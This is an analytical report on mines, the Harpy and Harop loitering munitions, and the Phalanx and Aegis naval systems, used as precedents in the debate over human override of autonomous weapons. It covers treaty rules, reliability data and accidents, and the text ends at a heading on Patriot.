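# Mines, Harpy and Phalanx as precedents for weapons that cannot be recalled

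## Mines: a timer in place of an operator

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once switched on, can strike without a further human decision. Governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, disagree over whether a human must be able to stop such a weapon after it is switched on. In this report, *activation* is the human act after which the weapon can strike on its own. An *engagement* is one attack on one target, from the decision to strike until impact or cancellation. To *abort* is to cancel an engagement that has already begun, which either an operator or the weapon itself may do. *Override* is a human's broader ability to stop, redirect or switch off the weapon after activation.

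For well over a century, armed forces have used weapons they could not recall. They have limited these weapons by keeping a human who can intervene, by building in an expiry, or by restricting the area and the targets, and they have often combined these methods.

Control over mines depends almost wholly on when they expire and where they are placed. A soldier lays and arms a mine, and the victim sets it off. Nobody decides on the engagement, and it is over too fast for anybody to abort. Lawmakers who wanted to restrain mines without banning them therefore had to regulate how long a mine stays live and who can reach it.

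### The one-hour rule of 1907

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) set a legal time limit on some naval mines that explode when a ship touches them. Under Article 1, a state may lay unanchored mines only if they become harmless within an hour of the person who laid them losing control of them. Because the hour runs from the loss of control rather than from the laying, the timer serves as a substitute for the operator.

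An anchored mine needed no such timer while its mooring held it in a known place, but it had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose. The same article forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. In present-day terms, a torpedo that fails in its one engagement may not drift into another.

The Convention had large gaps. States that did not yet own mines of this design promised only to convert their stock "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and the Convention applied to a war only if every party to the war had joined it. According to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied to any war since, although it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

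### Fences for some mines, timers for others

Land mines came under timer rules in 1996, when CCW states amended their 1980 protocol on mines. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, usually called Amended Protocol II, entered into force in December 1998, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The rules vary in strictness depending on whether a mine is meant for people or vehicles and how it was laid.

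Article 5 covers anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand. The user can lay mines that meet the Protocol's standard for self-destruction (a mechanism blows the mine up) and self-deactivation (the mine goes dead because a part it needs, such as a battery, has permanently run out). Mines that don't meet the standard must lie inside a marked perimeter that soldiers watch, with a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out, and the user must clear them before leaving. The guards can control who gets near a mine, but they cannot override it.

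This arrangement is weakest when a force retreats, because a force that loses the ground to enemy action no longer has to maintain the fence or clear the mines. Whoever takes the area must then protect civilians, but only "to the maximum extent feasible".

Article 6(2) prohibits states from using remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, meaning those delivered by artillery, rocket, mortar or aircraft, unless the mines meet the standard for self-destruction and self-deactivation. Fencing the minefield is not allowed as an alternative, because nobody can fence mines that an aircraft has just scattered behind enemy lines.

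Article 6(3) sets much looser rules for other remotely delivered mines, in practice those aimed at vehicles. "To the extent feasible", such mines must have an effective mechanism that destroys or disables them, plus a back-up that deactivates them. The design must ensure that the mine stops working once it no longer serves its military purpose. The article specifies no number of days and no failure rate. The state judges what is feasible, and the mine may stay active for as long as it serves the commander's purpose, whether that is an afternoon or a whole war. UNODA, UNMAS and GICHD's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2015), the record of a meeting hosted by two UN bodies and a Geneva demining centre, calls the result "a rather soft prohibition". States spent five years negotiating a firmer protocol on anti-vehicle mines and gave up in 2006, still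 divided over how detectable the mines should be and how long they should stay active. In 2026, a US proposal on autonomous weapons used the loose wording of Article 6(3) as its model.

Anti-vehicle mines also have a crude limit on targets. A person on foot will usually not set off a fuze triggered by a vehicle's weight or magnetic field, but a bus will. At the 2015 meeting, a UN demining officer described a commercial bus that hit such a mine in South Sudan, killing 6 people and wounding 10. Researchers at the meeting had counted 137 incidents worldwide in the first nine months of that year, and 54% of the casualties were civilians.

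### What the numbers permit

The Protocol's Technical Annex quantifies the standard for anti-personnel mines. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. After 120 days, with the back-up included, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine.

Take 10,000 armed mines. Up to 1,000 may still be live after day 30, and up to 10 after day 120. Of the 1,000 that outlasted the first mechanism, then, the back-up has to disable at least 990, and it may fail in at most 1% of them. More generally, if *s* is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *d* is the share of those whose back-up also fails, the limits are:

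- *s* ≤ 0.10
- *s* × *d* ≤ 0.001

The more reliable the self-destruct mechanism is, the less reliable the battery has to be as a back-up. If only 2% of mines fail to blow up on time, the back-up can be allowed to fail in 5% of those.

The Annex sets no further limit between day 30 and day 120, so a lawful minefield of 10,000 mines may still hold 1,000 working ones until day 120. Its figures are requirements for design and construction, so a state does not have to return to a battlefield and count the mines that still work.

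### Kuwait, 1991

The United States used 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Almost all were Gators, a mix of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft scatter from cluster dispensers. The timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, well within the later 30-day limit. The war ended five years before states adopted the amended text, so its mine use is evidence about the technology rather than about compliance with that text.

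The Pentagon rated the self-destruct mechanism as 99.99% reliable and reported that tests of almost 67,000 mines on a proving ground had left no live mines. At the rated reliability, the mines used in the whole war should have left about 12 duds, but a contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported 1,977.

The Department of Defense answered that the contractor had misidentified ordnance, and it had a good example: the contractor listed 746 duds of RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery, when US forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve the discrepancy, but it kept the data because the department supplied none of its own. The department's project manager for mines had also visited the clearance operation and judged its recording thorough and accurate.

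Even if the department is right about RAAM, the 99.99% figure is hard to defend. With every RAAM excluded, a single sector still had 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the expected total. The Army's 1998 field manual gave a failure rate of 2 to 5%. A later Army study put RAAM's dud rate above 7% with short-duration fuzes and above 10% with long-duration ones. Some Pentagon experts explained the Kuwait figure differently, suggesting that US forces had scattered many thousands more mines than they reported. That would lower the failure rate but raise other concerns.

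The same count looks less damning against the treaty standard. The 1,977 duds are 1.7% of all the mines used, and the treaty's 10% allowance would have covered more than 11,000. If the contractor's and the services' figures are right, 1.7% is a minimum, because the other six sectors and Iraq would add an unknown number of duds. Nothing in the evidence shows that the mines would have broken the 30-day limit.

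The 120-day limit would have allowed about 118 working mines, and nobody established how many of the duds could still work. Former employees of the contractor told GAO that what they believed were Gator mines had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. A mine that explodes from heat is arguably no longer functioning as a mine, but it can still injure or kill anyone nearby.

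These mechanisms work better on proving grounds than in the field, where sand buries mines, hard surfaces break them, and 5 to 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges. Colin King, a munitions specialist who spoke at the 2015 Geneva meeting, made the general point that tests cannot reproduce the conditions of war. He considered self-deactivation the most reliable safeguard, which makes sense because a battery runs down on its own, with no mechanism that has to trigger at the right moment.

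But the explosive remains after the battery dies. In the worked example, 990 inert mines may share the ground with 10 live ones on day 120, and a deminer cannot tell them apart by looking. GAO described a test in which an anti-tank Gator failed to explode when triggered, then activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. The Army manual therefore tells soldiers to treat any mine that outlives its timer as unexploded ordnance. Disposal teams wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a 50% margin, before approaching Gators, and then normally blow them up from a distance. Article 10 of Amended Protocol II requires the party in control of the ground to deal with all mines after the fighting, whether or not they have expired.

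A timer also does little to protect soldiers who do not know that it is running. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, by one Army account, and American units advanced into minefields they did not know about. The Pentagon's post-war reports proposed, among other remedies, a feature for turning scatterable mines on and off, so that commanders could override the timer and open a lane for their own troops.

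### Why Ottawa made no exception for timers

CCW states could not agree on a total ban in 1996, so those that wanted one negotiated it elsewhere. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* reprints the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Because the definition does not mention lifespan, the ban covers mines that stay active for four hours as well as those that stay active for forty years.

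The same definition excludes munitions that a soldier fires by command, the clearest example being the Claymore, a directional charge that sprays fragments across an arc. Human Rights Watch's *Back in Business?* (2005) explains that a party to the treaty may use a Claymore when a soldier sets it off, but not with a tripwire. The distinction is whether a person decides on each engagement or the victim causes it.

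At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for self-destructing mines and sent a team of generals to persuade its closest allies. The exception is worth considering because mines are notorious chiefly for killing people years after a war, and mines that self-destruct within 15 days rarely do. In the worked example above, self-destruction cuts the number of lasting hazards from 10,000 to 10. In its 2004 policy, the United States also argued that no other weapon protected troops in all the ways that mines did. The Gulf War does not support this second argument, because the Pentagon could show GAO no evidence that its mines had killed an enemy soldier, destroyed a vehicle or restricted anyone's movement.

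Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch later listed the allies' reasons for refusing. Self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail. Forces scatter these mines in great numbers over areas too large to map or mark, and the land still has to be cleared. Poorer states would have had to give up cheap mines while rich states kept expensive ones. Above all, a self-destructing mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is live.

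Better engineering cannot answer that last reply. Expiry shortens the time in which a civilian can step on a live mine, but the mine still cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. How much the remaining days matter depends on who is likely to walk there. The American case is fairly strong for an empty stretch of desert and very weak for a road that refugees are using. A force that scatters mines from the air has no fence or sentry on the ground to show it which situation it faces.

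### Spider and its "battlefield override"

The United States stayed out of the treaty but spent heavily on alternatives, and one of them, Spider, returned the decision to fire to an operator. Spider is a set of small munitions that soldiers place by hand and link to a control station. Each munition throws out tripwires, and when somebody touches one, the operator receives a signal and chooses whether to fire. The version the Army tested had up to 63 units with six grenade launchers each. It also kept self-destruction and self-deactivation, so it had a timer as well as an operator.

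The original design also had a switch that critics called a "battlefield override". Contrary to the usual meaning of override, the switch when on removed human control, so that the victim's step fired the munition. The Pentagon defended the feature in documents that Human Rights Watch quotes. Military chiefs judged that without it, Spider would not meet tactical conditions or "electronic countermeasures", meaning enemy jamming of the radio link. The Pentagon also said that the operator could "regain control of the munitions at any time".

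These two assurances are hard to reconcile. If the munitions are allowed to act alone because the link to the operator may be jammed, the operator cannot count on that link to take back control. Human Rights Watch objected on legal grounds, because a munition with a victim-activated mode fits the Ottawa Convention's definition of an antipersonnel mine. It asked that the programme's funding depend on removing the switch.

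Congress had more effect than the treaty. By 2008, the Army had removed the Spider munition's autonomous mode because of "congressional interest" and budget decisions, according to the Pentagon test office's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*. The Army then paid for two years of research into ways to compensate for the loss of that mode.

The weapon that remained was usable but demanding. *Spider*, from the same test office (DOT&E), describes a field test in May 2010 in which soldiers achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 missions. Success depended on good communication between the operator and the observers watching the ground, and on clear rules for when to fire. Of 43 new control units, 22 shut down permanently even though nobody had tampered with them, because the software and safety features were so complex. A platoon running 20 units for 60 hours could use up 86 disposable batteries,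 costing $2,400.

These are real drawbacks of keeping a human in control, though it is better for a munition to go dead by mistake than to stay live by mistake. The test did not settle the argument about jamming. The Army kept the operator in the next version anyway, according to DOT&E's *Spider Increment 1A M7E1 Network Command Munition* (2019).

### Leaving Ottawa, staying under the Protocol

Several states that had given up victim-activated mines have now decided that they need them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Ottawa Treaty, and the last exit, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least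 6,929 people in 2025, the highest toll since 2020, which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links partly to new use and production.

The five states are still listed as parties to Amended Protocol II in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, as are Ukraine, Russia and the United States. For the five, the ban has therefore given way to the older rule, which requires either a timer or a guarded fence.

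Article 5 fits their situation awkwardly. They want mines to slow an invasion, but a defender who loses ground to an invasion no longer has to fence or clear it. If they lay mines without timers, the ones nearest the border are the most likely to end up unguarded. Russia has loosened the fencing rule on its own side through a 2005 declaration, in which it reserved the right, under certain conditions, to count the state border as part of a minefield's marking.

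American policy on mines has been less stable than the treaty law. President Clinton aimed to join the Ottawa Treaty by 2006 if alternatives were ready. President Bush dropped that goal in 2004 and allowed self-destructing mines anywhere, with no end date. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden each rewrote the policy, in 2014, 2020 and 2022. A president can change such a policy alone, but the 30-day and 120-day limits on scattered anti-personnel mines are treaty obligations that have bound the United States since it joined the Protocol in 1999.

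## Harpy and Harop: the same kind of weapon without and with an operator's abort

Unlike a mine, which waits for its target, a loitering munition goes out to find one. It is an expendable armed aircraft that circles over an area and then dives on a target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) introduced Harpy in the 1980s to destroy the radars of air defence systems, and later developed Harop from it.

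IAI still sells both weapons. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, advertises a "fully autonomous" weapon that is fire-and-forget, meaning it needs no guidance from the operator after launch. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises a weapon that a human supervises from a distance and can abort. The two share a maker and much of their launch equipment, so comparing them is a fair way to judge the drawbacks of an operator's abort.

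### A Harpy mission from launch to impact

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, a trade-press account of an older version, describes the steps up to launch. Soldiers at a ground control centre plan the route and patrol area and program each munition. Harpy carries a library of hostile radar signals and attacks only radars whose signals match an entry. Just before launch, the crew tests the seeker against a radar simulator. A rocket then boosts the munition out of its canister. Launch counts as activation because no human has to decide anything afterwards.

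Harpy flies itself along the programmed waypoints and circles over the patrol area while its seeker searches for radar signals. When it detects a signal, it compares the signal with the library and ranks the threat. After a match, it dives almost vertically, homing on the emission, and its warhead explodes just above the antenna.

If the enemy crew switches the radar off before impact, Harpy can abort the dive and go back to circling. If no listed radar transmits during the whole mission, Harpy destroys itself over an area the planners chose. The newer Harpy NG can instead attack a secondary target or ditch, according to Watts and Bode's survey of 24 loitering munitions, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023).

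Harpy can therefore abort an attack only automatically, when the radar signal stops. The soldiers who launched the fire-and-forget version cannot call it back, although the enemy can make it break off by switching off the radar. The automatic abort does not protect civilians either. If an ambulance stops beside a radar that keeps transmitting, Harpy continues its dive because the signal has not changed.

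### Minutes against hours

Air forces also attack radars with anti-radiation missiles such as the American HARM, which homes on the same kind of signal. Nobody can recall a HARM either, but it is in the air only briefly. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, estimate the flight times by dividing each weapon's maximum range by its top speed:

- HARM: 90 km ÷ 1,200 km/h = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes
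- Harpy: 500 km ÷ 185 km/h = 2.7 hours, or 162 minutes

On these figures, Harpy stays up 36 times as long as HARM, but it is unclear which version of Harpy they describe. Watts and Bode, citing IAI's product page, give a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours, which is 120 times HARM's flight. Their range is shorter despite the longer endurance, probably because "range" means distance from the launcher in one case and total distance flown in the other. The nine hours may also describe only the NG version, whose redesign increased both range and endurance. The catalogue lists the warhead as high explosive but doesn't give its weight.

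Harpy's nine-hour endurance allows a rough estimate of how much ground it can search. Flying 200 km at 185 km/h takes about 65 minutes, which leaves almost eight hours over the patrol area. In that time Harpy could fly about 1,460 km, roughly 16 times the length of HARM's entire flight, and it would search 16 times as much ground if both seekers watched a strip of the same width. The estimate assumes top speed throughout, which would probably shorten Harpy's endurance. It also favors HARM, whose seeker has only a short time and a narrow field of view in which to find a target.

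The user therefore makes a different decision with each weapon. A HARM fired at no particular radar would probably hit nothing, so its user must have a known or likely target in mind. IAI says Harpy "can be launched without prior intelligence on the target's location". Harpy's user decides to attack whichever radars of the listed types transmit in the area over the next several hours. In that time, a ceasefire could begin or friendly troops could capture a radar site.

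The United States built a comparable weapon, LOCAAS, but decided against fielding it. Designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, it could fly 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, reports in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search grew wider or longer. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and introduced new vulnerabilities.

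### What Harop changed

Harop has that link, and it carries a camera in place of Harpy's radar seeker, according to Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, an article that IAI sponsored. The munition flies itself to a holding area, and an operator watches its video over a two-way connection. The operator directs it towards a target area, picks a target on the screen and authorises the attack. Harop then tracks the target and dives, but the operator can still abort the attack. IAI presents this as a way "to avoid collateral damage".

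On paper, Harop has the same reach as Harpy. Watts and Bode list a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours for both. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, written while IAI was still developing new versions, listed Harop with an endurance of six hours, a 23 kg warhead and a satellite data link.

An abort works only before the point of no return, after which nothing can cancel the engagement. DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, describes footage of a Harop diving at more than 250 miles per hour, or about 112 metres per second. At that speed the last kilometre takes about nine seconds. In that time the operator has to notice a civilian on the screen, decide to abort and send the command, and the weapon has to receive it. The abort is therefore most useful earlier, while the operator is still studying the target.

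Sources disagree on whether Harop always needs its operator. DIMSE lists a fully autonomous mode, and some analysts quoted by Watts and Bode say Harop homes on radars by itself. In its brochure, the maker, IAI, describes autonomous flight but keeps a human in the loop for the attack. IAI's account is more plausible for the camera-only version, which has no radar seeker. It does not rule out autonomous attacks by other configurations, or with software that recognises targets in the video.

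### When the link fails

Harop's brochure claims immunity to jamming of satellite navigation. That helps the munition navigate, but the operator's abort command travels over the data link, which an enemy can jam separately. The brochure does not specify what Harop does if the link fails.

The designer of a weapon with an operator's abort has to choose what it does by default when it loses its link to the operator. A munition that loses contact while circling could wait for the link to return, fly to a safe area and destroy itself, or search and attack alone. The last option would turn a Harop into something like a Harpy. If the link fails during the dive, when the abort matters most, a weapon that tracks its target with its own camera may be able to finish the attack, but the operator can no longer stop it.

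If the weapon defaults to abandoning its attack when it loses contact, the enemy can defend a radar with a jammer. If it defaults to attacking, the operator can abort only as long as the enemy fails to jam the link. The designers of Spider faced the same dilemma.

### The combat record

Azerbaijan's use of Harop is the best documented. In 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly attacked Armenian artillery and air defences with the weapon. Watts and Bode cite an Armenian defence ministry spokesman who said a Harop hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven.

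In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used Harops to destroy Armenian air defences, and an Azerbaijani presidential adviser called the weapon very effective. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, once loitering munitions had removed the air defences, Azerbaijan could attack tanks and other heavy equipment with little risk to its aircraft.

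According to the sponsored article in Naval News, "hundreds" of Harops achieved 98% mission success despite electronic countermeasures. The article does not name a war or define success, so the figure is weak evidence that the data link survives jamming. None of these accounts describes an operator calling off a dive. They show that armed forces will use a weapon with an abort in a major war, but not how often aborting an attack spares anyone.

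Harpy's own record is even thinner. In its brochure, IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but names no battle. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the study that accompanies their catalogue, note that it is unclear whether any force has fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode. As a precedent, Harpy shows that states bought a weapon they could not recall, but it is much weaker evidence that such a weapon is safe to use.

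### Whether a narrow target class makes recall unnecessary

The case for Harpy starts with its narrow range of targets. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* argues that Harpy behaves predictably because a human has preset the area and the radio frequencies, and the weapon cannot learn or change its rules, but concedes that some risk of collateral damage remains. Still, Harpy responds only to air defence radars, so it is unlikely to mistake a bus for its target, whereas an anti-vehicle mine can.

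Work defends the broader principle that once a human has ordered a lawful attack, the weapon may complete the remaining steps without supervision. Work considers a blanket rule requiring real-time supervision and a means of deactivation "neither realistic nor desirable", and says it could push commanders towards less precise unguided weapons. The example is an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each picks a vehicle and strikes within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators.

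That is a good argument about submunitions, but it doesn't apply well to Harpy. Submunitions act within seconds and fall on a group that a human selected, while Harpy may fly for hours before hitting a radar that nobody selected. LOCAAS is much more like Harpy, and the Pentagon thought its lack of supervision was too risky.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, bases the objection on what the person launching the weapon can know. A pilot who fires a HARM can consider whether the target radar is in a city, while a soldier who launches Harpy can weigh the likely harm only for radars across the whole area. Proportionality, the rule in international humanitarian law (IHL) that forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, is hard to apply to a target that nobody has found yet. A radar's signal identifies the type of radar but doesn't show whether civilians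 are nearby.

Scharre also points out that the damage is limited, because each Harpy can hit only one wrong target and a commander who learns of a mistake can stop launching more. But the commander may be unable to recall those already in the air. According to Defense Update, a battery of three trucks can launch 54 Harpies in a coordinated attack. All 54 might share the same error in their signal library.

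Bode and Watts argue that loitering munitions create uncertainty about where, when and against whom an armed force uses violence. Both this and CEPA's claim that Harpy is predictable can be right, because the rule Harpy follows is known in advance, but where and when it strikes depends on which enemy crew switches on its radar.

Much therefore depends on whether the attacker knows enough at launch to vouch for every possible radar site until the fuel runs out. That may be realistic over open sea or a closed military zone, but it is unrealistic over a populated region and becomes more so with every hour of flight. Bode and Watts want a treaty to limit how long and over how large an area such weapons may operate, and to keep them out of populated areas when they work autonomously. They also want a human to assess each specific target in real time, a standard that the fire-and-forget Harpy could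 not meet even over uninhabited land.

The argument that a weapon doesn't need recall if it attacks only military radars applies to a shrinking share of loitering munitions. Of the 24 in their catalogue, Bode and Watts count 14 designed for use against people and 18 advertised for use in populated areas. Even if the argument is right about anti-radar weapons, it does not justify omitting recall from those that target people.

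### Is an abort practicable for hunting radars?

An operator can supervise a Harop for hours while it is far from the launcher. This does not prove that an operator can do Harpy's job, because Harop finds targets with a camera and Harpy finds them by detecting radar signals.

Mini Harpy, a smaller relative, is the better test because it has both a radar seeker and a camera. When the seeker picks up an emission, the weapon can point the camera at the source so that the operator can inspect the target before approving the strike. Watts and Bode quote IAI's promise of control "up to the last moment". An abort is therefore technically compatible with hunting radars, although Mini Harpy combines them on a smaller scale. IAI lists a range of 100 km, an endurance of at least 80 minutes and a 7 kg warhead. It also offers fully autonomous operation as an option, which suggests that it expects some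 customers to want a weapon that can attack without approval.

LOCAAS, like Harpy, began as a design without an operator, and Just Security reports that developers gave a later version a human in the loop. Because both designs later gained an operator, it is hard to argue that loitering munitions are useless under human control.

However, air defences are among the places where a link to the operator is least dependable. Brookings observes that requiring human approval undermines these weapons where the enemy blocks communications, which is where they would be most useful. A mass attack also strains staffing, because an operator can watch only so many video feeds at once. Harop's example therefore supports an abort for missions with a working link and enough operators, but it doesn't settle what a force should do when it has neither.

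Jamming gives makers an obvious incentive to add autonomy in the final approach. If software keeps tracking the target after the operator has picked it, the weapon can finish the attack despite jamming. The operator still chooses the target but may lose the ability to abort. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author, describes a larger step while discussing Ukraine and "last-mile" autonomy. He says developers can now train image-recognition software on a specific class of target, such as Russian tanks, and put it on a loitering munition that flies to an area and searches by itself. The operator then no longer chooses the individual target either.

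Horowitz's example shows that this is feasible, and jamming is a plausible reason to want it, but the example does not show that makers build it because of jamming. IAI's 2025 brochures suggest a more divided market, since the company was still advertising Harop's human abort as a selling point alongside a Harpy that has none.

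## Phalanx and Aegis: automatic fire with a human watching

In *supervised mode*, a weapon engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, can work this way, and so can Aegis, the combat system that controls the missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. Both systems protect the ship their operators are on, whereas the operator who can abort a Harop may be far from the fighting.

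### How Phalanx fires and stops

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, a search radar and a tracking radar in one mount. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* describes a weapon that can run a whole engagement without help from the ship's other systems:

1. The search radar looks for objects approaching the ship.
2. The computer tests each object's speed and course. An object counts as a threat if it is moving at a missile's speed and could hit the ship.
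3. The tracking radar follows the threat and aims the gun.
4. The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, either continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100.
5. The radar tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer corrects the aim.
6. When the radar data indicate a kill, the gun stops and the search resumes.

Phalanx does not check whether an object is friendly, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong course at the wrong speed can meet the same criteria as a missile.

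In automatic mode, the operator activates the weapon, then watches from a control panel and can break off an engagement with a manual override. In manual mode, Phalanx still finds and tracks the threat, but it only displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator fires the gun. The operator then decides whether to engage but still relies on the machine to identify the target.

The operator can stop the gun but cannot recall rounds already fired. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* gives a muzzle velocity of 1,113 metres per second and a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres. If a missile at that range is closing at 300 metres per second, a round needs at least 1.05 seconds to reach it. At 75 rounds a second, about 80 rounds are already in the air when the operator stops the gun.

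At sea those rounds usually fall into empty water. The Army's land version, which shoots down mortar shells and rockets over bases, uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves, to reduce the risk to civilians and friendly troops. An operator can't stop a round after firing it, so the limit has to be built in, as it is with mines that expire.

### Aegis: rules written before the target appears

Aegis controls more weapons over much greater distances, and its main radar can track more than 100 targets. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes how a crew prepares it. Before deploying, the crew studies the likely threats in the region and writes if-then rules called "doctrine statements". The rules sort radar contacts by position, speed, heading, identity and whether they are in the air, on the surface or under water. They also use the reply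 to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

In simplified form, a rule for Aegis might be to engage any unidentified object flying low and fast towards the ship within a certain range. The crew should update the rules when the ship moves to another region. Much of the human judgment thus comes before any target appears, as it does with Harpy's library of radar signals.

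The mode determines how much Aegis does on its own. In manual operation, operators choose the target and order the launch. In semi-automatic operation, Aegis classifies the contact, calculates how to hit it and selects a weapon, then waits for a human to order the launch. In fully automatic operation, it launches unless somebody intervenes.

The US Navy normally does not fully automate Aegis. Crews build a human decision into the doctrine statements and have a Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. The operators Montgomery interviewed said they avoid full automation because they consider a decision to use lethal force the commanding officer's responsibility and because they do not trust Aegis enough to let it fire alone. They find it hard to predict how the doctrine statements will interact, and they know that coastlines and turbulent air can produce false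 radar contacts.

The Fire Inhibit Switch can only keep missiles from leaving the ship, and the crew needs a separate command to stop one in flight. A crew can therefore leave automatic mode and lock the launchers while a missile it has already fired keeps flying towards its target. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* describes a 2017 test in which a sailor mistakenly marked the target as friendly, which caused the SM-3 interceptor to destroy itself. The intercept failed, but it showed that at least one Aegis missile can be aborted after launch.

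### Counting the seconds

The Navy automated Phalanx for speed. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from a Navy weapons laboratory, that the Navy created such guns for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers a kilometre in just over three seconds.

The ship's radar cannot detect the missile until the missile rises above the radar horizon. The detection distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, that is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or 24.7 km. The other distances below are NavWeaps' figures for Phalanx, mainly for a version introduced in 1988. The last column is for a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of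 sound.

| Point in the approach | Distance from ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s | Time to impact at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar horizon | 24,700 m | 82 s | 25 s |
| Phalanx ranks the threat | 9,100 m | 30 s | 9 s |
| Phalanx opens fire | 3,600 m | 12 s | 4 s |
| Maximum effective range of the gun | 1,490 m | 5 s | 1.5 s |

An operator has 18 seconds to prevent Phalanx from firing at all against the slower missile and 5.5 seconds against the faster one, which is the time between the second and third rows.

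A person expecting a signal can press a button in under a second, but judging whether to press it takes longer. Suppose the operator needs two seconds to notice the threat on the display, ten to find out whether a friendly aircraft is in that direction, and one to act. The total of 13 seconds fits within the 18 seconds, with little to spare, but not within the 5.5. The operator also has no time to check several missiles one after another, and Phalanx can rank six threats at once.

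Montgomery concludes that relying on a human as the last safeguard is becoming more dangerous as supersonic missiles spread. The paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer is lost because its crew has set Aegis to wait for permission. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for real missiles that arrive without warning, but it applies less well to mistakes, because the aircraft that crews have mistaken for attackers were often slower and in view for longer.

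### Two accidents with the gun

In February 1991, Iraq fired a Silkworm missile at the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. According to RallyPoint's *Missile attack on battleship USS Missouri*, the Phalanx on the escorting frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile. RallyPoint is a forum for military personnel, so its account is weak evidence. In other accounts, the gun was in automatic mode and several rounds hit Missouri.

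Jarrett's crew could have switched the gun off, but they had good reason to leave it on because a real missile was on its way. A burst of 100 rounds lasts only 1.3 seconds, so it was probably over by the time anyone saw where the gun was pointing.

In June 1996, a US A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise in the Pacific when Yugiri's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's reach. The officer could have prevented the accident by waiting, but once the gun was free to fire, it tracked and hit the aircraft automatically.

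### Iran Air 655: correct data, wrong decision

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew rather than Aegis chose the target, and the captain authorised the launch of two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked properly. The system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. They had reason to expect one because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had left from, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Vincennes was also in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

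The captain could have held fire, and anyone who read the altitude correctly could have objected more forcefully. One crew member did say that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The inquiry attributed the misreadings to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit what they expected. Leaving the decision to the captain did not help, because he acted on a false report.

### Patriot in 2003: trusting the machine

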